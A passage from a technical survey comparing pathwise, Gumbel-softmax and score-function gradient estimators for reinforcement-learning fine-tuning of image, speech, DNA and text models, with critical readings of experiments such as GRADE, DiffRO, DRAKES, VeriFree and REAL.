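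Collapse also occurs in score-function training. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses it in models trained with DDPO. The pathwise estimator reaches high rewards sooner, so it also reaches over-optimisation sooner. These experiments compare the two estimators at equal training effort. To find out whether the pathwise estimator loses more diversity for the same gain, researchers would have to compare them at equal reward.

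### From Stable Diffusion to flow models

The 2023 experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so their exact ratios don't show how today's training methods compare. Score-function methods have continued to develop since then. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) covers GRPO for image generators as well as DDPO.

Many newer generators are flow models, which turn the initial noise into an image along a smooth path. Nothing is random after that noise is drawn, so the steps have no probabilities for DDPO or GRPO to differentiate, and using these methods requires adding noise during sampling. The pathwise estimator doesn't need this added noise, but its memory problem is worse for video because each denoising step has to process many frames.

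Memory limits can affect score-function methods as well. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a DDPO baseline used the log-probabilities of only two denoising steps because more did not fit in memory. This limit comes from the implementation, since each term in DDPO's sum involves a single network call and a program can compute the terms one at a time and add them up. Leaving out most of the terms may make the score-function method look worse than it is.

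### What carries over to text

The pathwise estimator's large gains in image generation depended on a chain of derivatives from the weights to the reward. In ordinary text generation, sampled tokens break that chain and make every pathwise derivative zero, even though rewards still differ between replies. DDCG's test would therefore fail on every prompt where the rewards vary, and DDCG would always choose the score-function estimator.

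Soft tokens would restore the derivatives but could make the test unreliable. If a reward model varies smoothly over mixtures of embeddings, the test passes even when the slopes between tokens point away from the better token. Suh and colleagues' cap would be a better check because it compares the pathwise estimate with an unbiased estimate computed from real replies. But that unbiased estimate is very noisy for a model with billions of parameters, so the confidence bound would probably exceed any useful tolerance, and the rule would again choose the score-function estimator.

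The lessons about long chains apply to any text model with a continuous path to its reward, such as Han and colleagues' flow language model, which refines embeddings over many steps before decoding them. As with images, a trainer has to decide how many steps to differentiate through, and a short, biased gradient may work better than the full one.

The reward model's gradient is also more useful for images than for text. A slightly altered image is still an image, so the gradient describes a change that the generator can make, whereas a slightly altered token embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

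## Experiments that train text models through a differentiable reward model

A trainer can pass a reward model's gradient to an ordinary language model by using soft tokens in place of sampled ones. Only experiments can show whether this works, because it depends on the reward model's gradients at points between real tokens. Most experiments so far use short film reviews, synthetic speech, or DNA and protein sequences.

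### From the reward back to the weights

Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, describes the procedure for a model that writes one token at a time:

1. The policy reads the prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program adds Gumbel noise and applies a softmax, which gives a list of weights $\tilde y_1$.
2. The program averages the rows of the policy's embedding table $E$ under those weights. It feeds the result, $\tilde y_1^\top E$, back into the policy as if it were the embedding of an ordinary token.
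3. The policy scores the next token, and the cycle repeats up to a length limit.
4. The program applies the same weights to the reward model's own embedding table, and the reward model scores the whole sequence.
5. The program subtracts the KL penalty and backpropagates through the reward model and every generation step to the policy's weights.

The gradient of the reward $R$ then has a term for each position:

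$$\nabla_\theta R = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde y_t}\,\frac{d\tilde y_t}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d\tilde y_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \tilde y_t}{\partial\theta} + \sum_{s<t}\frac{\partial \tilde y_t}{\partial \tilde y_s}\,\frac{d\tilde y_s}{d\theta}.$$

The sum over $s<t$ accounts for the effect of earlier tokens on later ones. In a 64-token reply, the first token affects the reward both directly and through the 63 tokens that follow it, and the gradient includes both effects. This gives more detailed feedback than a single reward shared by the whole reply, but it requires a long chain of derivatives, like those that led to exploding gradients in simulators and image generators.

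In the soft version, both models receive blends of embeddings throughout training. The straight-through version, GRADE-STE, gives both models real tokens and uses the soft weights only to compute the gradient. Its temperature affects the gradient but not the text, because the token with the largest noisy score is the same at every temperature.

To save memory, Nel keeps only the 256 highest-scoring tokens at each step. The policy can't choose the other tokens, and their scores get no gradient from the reward.

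### The shared vocabulary

Like Hu and colleagues' surrogate, step 4 works only if both models number their tokens the same way. Nel ensures this by building the policy and the reward model from the same base model, which rules out most existing graders. Nel writes that the straight-through version produces discrete text "that can be evaluated by any reward function", but this holds only for the forward pass. The backward pass needs a derivative, which a unit test does not return. For rewards that need discrete text, Nel recommends PPO in the paper's discussion.

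PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a score-function method. Like GRPO, it reuses each batch for several clipped updates, but it takes its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward.

### GRADE on film reviews

In Nel's experiment, the task was to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. The policy was Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with four billion parameters, trained with LoRA adapters. Each prompt was the first sentence or two of a review from the IMDB dataset, and the policy added at most 64 tokens.

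The reward model was a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier on top. Nel trained the classifier on 5,000 labelled reviews, and it classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly. The prompts came from separate sets of 10,000 reviews for training the policy, 2,000 for validation and 25,000 for the final test. Each method ran for 250 steps of 16 replies, or 4,000 in total.

| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Reported gradient spread | KL from the starting model | Training time |
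|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 | About 10 to 12 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 | Near zero | 1 hour |
| GRADE, soft tokens | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 | No figure | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | No figure | Falls during training | 1.5 hours |

The soft version did badly in training, where its reward stayed near 0.35. Its gradient norms sometimes exceeded 200, although clipping limited the updates. Nel blames the mismatch between soft training and hard testing. The temperature was close to 2 throughout, so the policy was trained on heavily blended embeddings that were absent in testing.

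At least on this task, the straight-through version clearly raised the reward model's score for text made of real tokens. This is the useful result, because the straight-through gradient can in theory have the wrong sign. The experiment doesn't establish Nel's larger claim that GRADE-STE is a more effective alternative to reinforcement learning.

### Problems with the comparison

All four methods used a learning rate of 0.00001. The AdamW optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a consistent gradient moves the weights much further than a noisy one at the same learning rate. REINFORCE ended with a divergence near zero, which suggests its policy had hardly changed. A higher learning rate or more steps might have helped. REINFORCE took half the time per step, so it could have run twice as many steps in the same time.

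The comparison methods were also weak. REINFORCE used a running average of past rewards as its baseline and did not compare replies to the same prompt. Nel discusses leave-one-out baselines and GRPO but tested neither. The results table also omits the untrained model. If about half of that model's continuations were already positive, PPO's result of 0.510 would mean that PPO learned almost nothing, more likely because of the set-up than the estimator.

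The divergence is the most worrying number. Suppose again that half of the starting model's continuations were positive. A policy that kept only those would get a nearly perfect score at a divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69. A divergence of 10 corresponds to keeping about one continuation in 22,000, so GRADE-STE must have changed much more than the sentiment of the text. It may have settled on a few stock phrases that the classifier scores highly.

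Nel set the KL coefficient to 0.1, so a divergence of 10 to 12 subtracts 1.0 to 1.2 from the objective Nel gives. On that objective, GRADE-STE finished between about −0.24 and −0.44, and REINFORCE at about 0.6. If GRADE-STE's policy started at the reference model and the reward is a probability, its penalty rose from zero by more than the reward could have gained, so the loss should have gone up. Yet Nel describes the loss as falling throughout. Perhaps the plotted divergence isn't the quantity in the loss. Either way, the four policies diverged from the starting model by very different amounts, and their rewards aren't comparable without taking that into account.

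Nel tested the policies only with the reward model that had trained them, and reported no measure of fluency. An independent grader could have shown whether the reviews were still readable.

Nel reports no repeated runs with different random seeds either. The table lists 0.763 with a spread of 0.344, which appears to be the variation between replies. With 25,000 test reviews, that gives a standard error of about 0.002, so the test set is large enough to measure this trained model's average score precisely. But the standard error doesn't measure how much the result would change if Nel trained the model again.

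The significance tests don't help with this, because they compare rewards from the last fifth of each training run, and successive steps of one run aren't independent. Soft GRADE's rewards were also significantly lower than PPO's in these comparisons, but it scored higher than PPO on the test set (0.590 versus 0.510). The reward model scored blended embeddings during soft GRADE's training but scored text on the test set.

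Nel also reports that GRADE-STE generalises best, citing a test reward higher than its best validation reward. But validation took place every 100 steps and the test came after step 250, so a policy still improving could score higher on the test because it had trained for longer.

### The claim of lower variance

Nel attributes the result to low-variance gradients, but labels the numbers for gradient spread as variances in the table's heading and as standard deviations in the text. Nel reports that REINFORCE's number is "over 14×" GRADE-STE's. REINFORCE's gradient variance is therefore over 14 times as large if the numbers are variances, and about 200 times as large if they are standard deviations.

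Neither ratio measures the quality of the gradients, because the spread has to be compared with the size of the true gradient, which Nel doesn't report. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 cuts the standard deviation of its gradient a hundredfold without making the gradient more informative. The large divergence is better evidence that GRADE-STE's updates were consistent, since they added up over 250 steps instead of cancelling, though consistent updates can still be biased.

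Nel also sketches a proof that the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than REINFORCE under "mild regularity conditions", which the sketch doesn't list. The claim can't be right in general. The oscillating reward $\sin(50x)$ is a counterexample for pathwise estimates, and the binary token from *REBAR* is a counterexample for Gumbel-softmax at low temperatures.

Nel's second proposition, that the variance of the Gumbel-softmax gradient increases as the temperature falls, conflicts with the first. The variance of REINFORCE doesn't depend on that temperature, so the Gumbel-softmax variance, which grows without limit, must exceed it at some point. Nel's measurements also contradict the first proposition, because the soft version it describes had a spread of 68.44.

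The experiment also does not test the proposed remedy for bias, gradually lowering the temperature. The temperature was scheduled to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but it was still about 1.82 after 250 steps.

### Speech tokens

Better-controlled evidence comes from speech synthesis. CosyVoice 2 is a text-to-speech system in which a language model with half a billion parameters converts text into speech tokens. Two other networks then turn the tokens into sound.

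*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) trains the language model in a text-to-speech system with a method called DiffRO. The reward model is a speech recogniser, and the reward is the log-probability it assigns to the text the system was supposed to read aloud. The gradient reaches the language model through Gumbel-softmax tokens.

An ordinary recogniser takes sound as input and has no table of speech tokens. Gao, Du and Zhang replaced the first layers of an existing recogniser with an embedding table for CosyVoice's tokens and trained it on more than 13,000 hours of audio. This solves the shared-vocabulary problem but makes the recogniser less accurate. It got 11.3% of words wrong on an English test, compared with 8.67% for the original, though the gap was small in Chinese.

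They measured the results by running other recognisers on the finished audio, a check that GRADE lacks. On the Seed-TTS benchmark, the word error rate fell from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. It also fell in Japanese and Korean, which together made up a small part of the training text. So the gain wasn't confined to the reward model's scores.

DiffRO also beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. On a version of CosyVoice 2 fine-tuned for particular speakers, the English error rate fell from 4.26% to 3.28% with DPO and to 2.57% with DiffRO. But the DPO pairs were chosen partly for similarity to the speaker's voice, so the two methods had somewhat different objectives.

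In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to reach a chosen quality rating on a scale of 1 to 5. The reward model predicts the rating from the speech tokens, and a separate program rates the audio:

| Target rating | Rating predicted from the tokens | Rating of the finished audio |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.82 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 |

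The predicted rating followed the target closely, but the audio hardly changed. Gao, Du and Zhang attribute this to the later networks, which were trained on clean recordings and remove noise from whatever tokens they receive. The gradient passed only through the token-based reward model, so the policy's training did not account for the effect of those networks.

### DiffRO against GRPO

*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares DiffRO with GRPO on CosyVoice 2. Both methods reward accurate recognition. The test set is harder than Seed-TTS, so the error rates are higher.

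| Training method | Word errors, Chinese | Word errors, English | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Speaker similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28% | 6.07% | 77.6 | 70.9 |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 5.97% | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 5.69% | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| Both, on all replies | 3.78% | 6.24% | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| Both, with a filter | 3.38% | 5.40% | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Both, with a filter and a duration reward | 3.33% | 5.28% | 77.4 | 70.4 |

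DiffRO removed about 20% of the Chinese errors and 6% of the English ones, while GRPO removed 13% and 2%. All the methods made the voice slightly less like the target speaker's, and this effect was a little larger for DiffRO than for GRPO. GRPO's results got rapidly worse after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO's stayed stable.

This test is fairer than Nel's because the score-function method made real progress, but it is one set of runs from the team that developed DiffRO, with no repeats reported. The advantage is modest, much smaller than the gap between pathwise and score-function training in image generators.

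Simply combining DiffRO with GRPO worked worse than DiffRO alone. When the policy samples at a high temperature, some replies repeat the same tokens and never stop, and Gao, Li and colleagues found that differentiating the reward on these replies is harmful. Their filter applies the DiffRO gradient only to replies that score above their group's average, while GRPO still uses every reply. This fits the theory of slopes between tokens, since a derivative taken at a bad reply describes the effect of small changes to that reply and doesn't show how to reach a different one.

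The duration reward penalises a reply for being longer or shorter than the median of its group. Without this penalty, policies trained for recognition tend to speak more slowly, which makes their speech easier to transcribe. Reply length is discrete, so the reward can't be differentiated, and GRPO is used to train the policy on it.

DiffRO scores speech tokens directly with a token-based recogniser, which avoids synthesising the audio, the slowest part of a training step. GRPO could also skip synthesis by using the same recogniser.

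*CosyVoice 3* (2025) adopts DiffRO as its reinforcement-learning step. The method has therefore gone further in speech than in text.

Human listeners were less impressed when the reward was for emotional speech. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked 20 native Mandarin speakers to rate 50 sentences from each system on a scale of 1 to 5. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on emotional recordings, DiffRO raised the emotion score from 3.52 to 3.65 and lowered the naturalness score from 3.72 to 3.61. The researchers heard mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model apparently scored as emotional. The confidence intervals for naturalness overlap, so the decline isn't certain.

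They smoothed the reward model by training it with less confident labels, mixtures of recordings, and embeddings shifted slightly in the most misleading direction. The last two directly constrain its behavior away from the original training examples. With the smoothed reward model, the same training produced a policy that scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness. They didn't run a score-function method on either reward model, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO would have produced the same clicks.

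### Models that fill in masked sequences

A discrete diffusion model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over many steps, working on all positions at once. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRAKES, a method that carries soft tokens from each step to the next and backpropagates the reward through the steps.

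Their main tests use DNA and proteins, which suit soft tokens unusually well. DNA has four letters and proteins are built from 20 amino acids, so a reward model can score far fewer mixtures incorrectly than it could with a vocabulary of many thousands of words. The generator and the reward model also share a vocabulary without any extra work.

In the DNA task, the model generates sequences of 200 letters that should make a gene more active in liver cells. Wang, Uehara and colleagues trained one reward model on half of the chromosomes and a second, used only for evaluation, on the other half. They also used a separate classifier to predict whether the cell's machinery could reach each sequence, and compared the frequencies of three-letter combinations in the generated sequences with those in highly active natural sequences.

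| Training | Predicted activity | Classified as accessible | Correlation with natural sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| DRAKES, 25 steps differentiated | 6.17 | 95.9% | 0.57 |
| DRAKES, 50 steps | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| DRAKES, 75 steps | 4.61 | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| DRAKES, 50 steps, no KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |

Generation takes 128 steps. As with images, differentiating through more of them gave a lower reward, even though doing so omits less of the gradient. The main results are averages over three random seeds, but the figures for 25 and 75 steps have no reported spread.

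Removing the KL penalty raised the predicted activity but worsened both other measures. The second reward model did not reveal this, because different chromosomes contain similar sequences and the two models share many errors. In the protein task without the penalty, the evaluation model predicted that every protein would be stable, but a structure-prediction program predicted that only 34% would fold into the required shape. With the penalty, 79% met both requirements.

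There is also a small test on text, in which a diffusion model with 130 million parameters generated 20 tokens at a time. Training differentiated through the last five of 20 steps to raise a classifier's score for avoiding toxic language. The average score rose from 7.00 to 10.04. A method that steers the model during generation, without this training, reached 9.82. No second grader checked the text, so the result has the same weakness as Nel's.

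DRAKES had no score-function baseline in any of these tasks. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (Zekri and Boullé, 2025) provides a score-function method, SEPO, that handles non-differentiable rewards and doesn't keep the whole chain of generation steps in memory for the backward pass.

The obstacle is that nobody can easily compute the probability $q(x)$ of a finished sequence. The network instead outputs ratios $s(x)_y = q(y)/q(x)$ between the probabilities of two sequences. Zekri and Boullé rewrite the score-function gradient in terms of these ratios:

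$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = -\sum_x q(x)R(x)\sum_{y\ne x} q(y)\,\nabla\log s(x)_y.$$

This is the familiar estimator, because $\nabla\log s(x)_y$ equals $\nabla\log q(y) - \nabla\log q(x)$. Since probabilities sum to 1, the first term adds up to $-\nabla q(x)$. The second adds up to $-(1-q(x))\nabla\log q(x)$, which equals $\nabla q(x) - \nabla\log q(x)$. The two $\nabla q(x)$ terms cancel, so the inner sum is $-\nabla\log q(x)$.

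The network gives ratios only for sequences that differ from $x$ in one token, so a program can't compute the whole inner sum. The weights $q(y)$ are also unknown. Zekri and Boullé estimate them from extra samples, an approximation that is exact only in the limit of many samples. SEPO then adds clipping in the style of PPO and GRPO. DRAKES and SEPO therefore both give biased gradients for these models. The bias in DRAKES depends on how the reward model behaves on inputs that lie between tokens, and the bias in SEPO depends on the approximated sums and the clipping.

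### Soft tokens without a reward gradient

Training with soft tokens doesn't require the pathwise estimator. In "soft thinking", a language model reasons in blended embeddings, which may carry more information than a single word, and then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, train models to reason this way without differentiating the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

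The score-function estimator needs a probability for whatever the policy did, and a blend computed directly from the policy's probabilities involves no chance. Zheng and colleagues therefore add Gumbel noise $\epsilon_i$ to each token's log-probability, giving $g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i$, and form the blend from these values. They treat the noisy values as the action. The log-density of the values is

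$$\sum_i \left[-(g_i-\log p_i) - e^{-(g_i-\log p_i)}\right],$$

and its gradient, with the values $g_i$ held fixed, is $\sum_i (1-e^{-\epsilon_i})\,\nabla\log p_i$. The program multiplies this by the reply's advantage, as in GRPO. If a token drew noise of 2, its factor is 0.86, and if it drew −1, the factor is −1.72. After a correct answer, the update therefore favours tokens whose weight in the blend was increased by chance.

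The SofT-GRPO paper calls its method "Gumbel reparameterization", which is easy to mistake for the method in GRADE. Both sample soft tokens the same way, but GRADE differentiates the reward through the soft token, while SofT-GRPO differentiates only the density of the noise. SofT-GRPO therefore doesn't need a differentiable reward, and a string matcher can serve as the grader.

The drawback is a noisier score, because each position now has a random number for every candidate token instead of the single random choice in ordinary sampling. For three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variances of the score's three components add up to 2.14, compared with 0.62 for a sampled token, and the difference grows with the number of candidates.

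Results also depend on where the noise is added. An earlier method added Gaussian noise directly to the blended embedding. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so many different changes to the token weights produce the same shift in the embedding, and the update can't assign credit to the right token. Zheng and colleagues report that this method improved pass@32 but severely reduced average accuracy.

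On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 0.13 percentage points on pass@1 and 2.19 points on pass@32. The pass@1 difference is too small to mean much, but the pass@32 difference suggests that soft reasoning makes repeated attempts more varied. SofT-GRPO needed only the verifier's scores for training.

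## Experiments with rewards that can be differentiated in part

A reply to a reasoning problem usually consists of long reasoning followed by a short final answer. As before, the reward can't be differentiated through the sampled reasoning. But if the trainer knows the correct answer, the reward can use the probability the policy assigns to that answer instead of sampling one, as the reference-answer reward does. This probability has an exact derivative with respect to the policy's weights, which can be computed without soft tokens or a second model.

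### Averaging out the answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this fact in a training method called VeriFree. For a single question, let $z$ be the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $y^\star$ the only string that the verifier accepts. The verifier's average reward over the policy's possible answers is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star] = \pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z),$$

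where $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ is 1 for the correct string and 0 for any other. The expected reward is therefore $J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z)$. Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms, as it does for any reward that depends on $\theta$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z) + \nabla\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z)\right].$$

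The first term is a score-function estimate for the reasoning, with the probability of the correct answer as the reward. The second term equals $\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z)$, which is supervised training on the correct answer, weighted by that answer's probability.

VeriFree averages out the answer instead of sampling it, which can't raise the variance of the gradient estimate. For any given reasoning, the usual estimate with a sampled answer equals VeriFree's estimate on average. Its variance is therefore VeriFree's variance plus the average variance from sampling the answer, which is never negative. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellisation.

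Take the question "What is 3/8 + 1/8?" again. Half the time the policy reasons correctly and then writes "1/2" with probability 0.9. The other half, it adds the denominators too and then writes "1/2" with probability 0.1. One logit controls which reasoning it produces. The expected reward is 0.5, and its derivative with respect to that logit is 0.2. The estimates from one reply are:

| Estimate | Possible values | Average | Standard deviation |
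|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Answer averaged out | 0.45, −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Sampled answer, baseline of 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Answer averaged out, baseline of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is a product of the symmetrical two-way choice, and a real policy wouldn't reach it.

Averaging over final answers helps more when the answer is still uncertain after the reasoning. If the two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, averaging would only reduce the standard deviation without a baseline from 0.255 to 0.250. The benefit is often small for long reasoning, which tends to state its result before the final answer begins. Averaging over answers also doesn't remove the noise from hundreds of sampled reasoning tokens.

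Averaging helps more when correct answers are rare. Suppose four of eight pieces of reasoning give the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the other four give it 0.002. All eight sampled answers would be wrong more than nine times in ten, and the group would then give no gradient. The probabilities would still show which four were better.

VeriFree subtracts a leave-one-out baseline only in the reasoning term. The trainer supplies the correct answer instead of sampling it, so the gradient of the answer's log-probability doesn't average to zero, and subtracting a baseline from that gradient's weight would bias the update. Removing the baseline from the reasoning term lowered the smallest model's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

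Inserting the correct answer can also make the edited text split into tokens differently from the policy's own text at the join, because a tokeniser may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with whatever follows it. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the reasoning one character before the end of the tag. Training became unstable when they ended it after the whole tag.

### VeriFree against a model-based verifier

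Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checks whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. They tested the trained models on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

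| Model and test | Before training | Trained with the verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The table supports the claim that VeriFree can replace this verifier, but it is weaker evidence that VeriFree is better, because the two methods differ by at most 1.3 points, with no reported spread between repeated runs. VeriFree also saves the memory and computation that a verifier needs, because it scores a reply with one extra forward pass through the policy.

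On the 8B model, VeriFree reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than training with a verifier, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to lower variance. The comparison can't isolate that cause because the rewards also differed. The verifier can misjudge an answer, and its reward included penalties for bad formatting and for answers much longer or shorter than the reference. A cleaner test would compare the score from an exact string matcher with the average of that score on the same questions.

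Zhou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between MMLU-Pro accuracy and the average probability of the correct answer over the course of training. Both numbers tend to rise as a model trains, so the correlation is weak evidence that the probability can tell good reasoning from bad on a single question. In a separate, more informative run, the model trained on data with all the mathematics removed and still improved on mathematics tests.

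### Several correct phrasings

VeriFree is equivalent to the verifier only if there is one correct string. Suppose the reference is "1/2", and one piece of reasoning leads to "1/2" or "0.5" with equal probability. Another leads to "1/2" with probability 0.6 and "1/4" with probability 0.4. A symbolic checker would give the first an average reward of 1 and the second 0.6. VeriFree gives them 0.5 and 0.6, so the reasoning that leads to a wrong answer 40% of the time gets the higher reward.

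To measure how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues collected several correct phrasings of the answer to each problem in a mathematics training set, and trained the 1.7B model with and without them. The extra phrasings improved results slightly on four mathematics tests. This is reassuring for short mathematical answers but not conclusive for longer ones, because the main training set contained only answers of fewer than seven tokens. If an answer has twenty tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole string has a probability of about 0.01, even when the policy would nearly always express the same idea in other words.

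### Rewarding the log-probability instead

Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, also score reasoning by the known answer, but they use the logarithm of its probability. JLB has the same two terms as the reward in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. LaTRO also subtracts the log-ratio between the current policy and a reference policy, which amounts to a KL penalty on the reasoning. For reasoning that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, the weights before any baseline are:

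| Method | Weight on the reasoning's score | Weight on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| JLB | −4.6 | 1 |
| LaTRO | −4.6, minus the log-ratio | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues note that JLB's developers found such methods consistently weaker than training with a verifier. They hypothesize that the fixed weight of 1 is the cause. If the reasoning concludes that seven apples are left and the correct answer is six, JLB and LaTRO still train the policy at full strength to write "6" after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own conclusions. VeriFree hardly trains on such a reply because the probability of "6" is tiny. Zhou and colleagues did not include JLB or LaTRO among the baselines they trained.

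The weight is 1 because JLB maximizes the average log-probability of the correct answer, not its average probability, and the derivative of a log-probability is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid z)$. The two objectives can rank policies differently. For example, a policy whose two equally likely pieces of reasoning give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 is right 45% of the time, while a policy that gives it 0.3 after both is right 30% of the time. But the probability of 0.0001 pulls the first policy's average log-probability down to −4.66, compared with −1.20 for the second, so JLB prefers the less accurate policy.

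### Rewards that depend on the parameters

A trainer can also compute a reward from the policy's own probabilities and then treat it as a constant, like a score from an outside grader. This drops the gradient term that comes from differentiating the reward. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect while training judges that write feedback on a reply and then score it numerically.

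After the feedback $c$, the judge has a probability for each digit. REAL uses the average score, $\hat y_\theta = \sum_k k\,\pi_\theta(k\mid c)$, and compares it with the target $y^\star$:

$$r = -(\hat y_\theta - y^\star)^2 + \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid c).$$

The score-function term makes feedback that leads to accurate scores more likely. The derivative of $r$ corrects the score that follows the feedback.

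Suppose the target is 5 and the judge gives 4 and 5 equal probability whatever feedback it writes. With $\lambda = 0$, every reply has an average score of 4.5 and a reward of −0.25, so the score-function term with a leave-one-out baseline is zero. But the derivative of the reward with respect to the logit that favours 5 over 4 is 0.25. Training that treats the reward as constant omits this derivative and makes no update, even though the judge's average score is 0.5 below the target.

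The same loss occurs with any score that a program computes from the policy's own activations, because the activations change with the parameters too.

REAL changes the original objective, whereas VeriFree keeps it and only removes noise. Suppose the target score is 4 and a judge gives 3 half the time and 5 half the time. The judge's average score has a squared error of 0, but every sampled score has a squared error of 1. The change makes sense for REAL because the trained judge also outputs the average at test time.

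Zhang and colleagues multiplied the derivative term by a weight and tried setting the weight to zero. The results below are averages over four benchmarks for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow the target scores, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Training | Pearson correlation | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 63.2 | 1.103 |
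| Reward of 1 for the exact score | 64.1 | Not given |
| Squared error of the most likely score | 63.4 | Not given |
| REAL, no derivative term | 67.3 | 0.980 |
| REAL, derivative weight 0.01 | 67.9 | 0.968 |
| REAL, derivative weight 1 | 66.7 | 0.935 |

Dropping the derivative lowered the correlation by only 0.6 points from the best setting. Even without it, REAL was 3.2 points ahead of ordinary training with a reward for the exact score. So most of the gain came from scoring the judge's whole distribution, which distinguishes feedback that makes the correct score 90% likely from feedback that makes it 80% likely. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to combining this reward with the two-term gradient, but the second term seems to contribute little in their own test.

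This result may not extend to other settings. The supervised starting point had already been trained with the same derivative term, so few errors of that kind may have remained. However, runs from a model without that preparation also showed a small effect, with correlations of 57.7 without the derivative term, 58.8 at a weight of 0.01 and 57.9 at a weight of 1. The feedback and the score also share all their parameters, so updates to the feedback can change the score's probabilities indirectly.

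None of the weights in the table tests the exact gradient, because REAL divides the advantages in the score-function term by their standard deviation and clips them to the range from −1 to 1. A weight of 1 on the derivative would give the exact gradient if the score-function term were unchanged. But if the standard deviation is 0.2, for example, the division makes that term five times as large, and the derivative would need a weight of 5 to keep the original balance. Of the weights in the table, 1 gave the smallest squared error, which is what the main part of the reward measures.

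### A likelihood reward held constant

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) rewards reasoning with the log-probability of the correct answer but deliberately treats that reward as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight on the correct answer's derivative is therefore 0, compared with 1 in JLB. If the correct answer is 6 and the reasoning ends in seven, this avoids training the policy to write "6" after that reasoning. However, it also removes the gradient that directly trains the policy to produce the correct answer.

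They compared this reward with a 0/1 reward, using the same training data and GRPO for both. GeneralThinker adds a separate adjustment for each reasoning token.

| Training | Average accuracy, seven mathematics and science tests | Average accuracy, four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.76% | 31.21% |
| 0/1 reward | 31.48% | 34.56% |
| Log-probability reward | 31.49% | 36.37% |
| GeneralThinker | 33.97% | 37.04% |

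The log-probability reward matched the 0/1 reward on mathematics and science and beat it on all four general tests. In REAL's experiments, a log-probability method with the two terms of JLB also beat the exact-score reward, with a correlation of 66.3 compared with 64.1. So the poor results that Zhou and colleagues cite don't hold for log-probability rewards in general. Piao and Park don't test a version that keeps the answer's derivative, so their results don't show whether dropping it helped.

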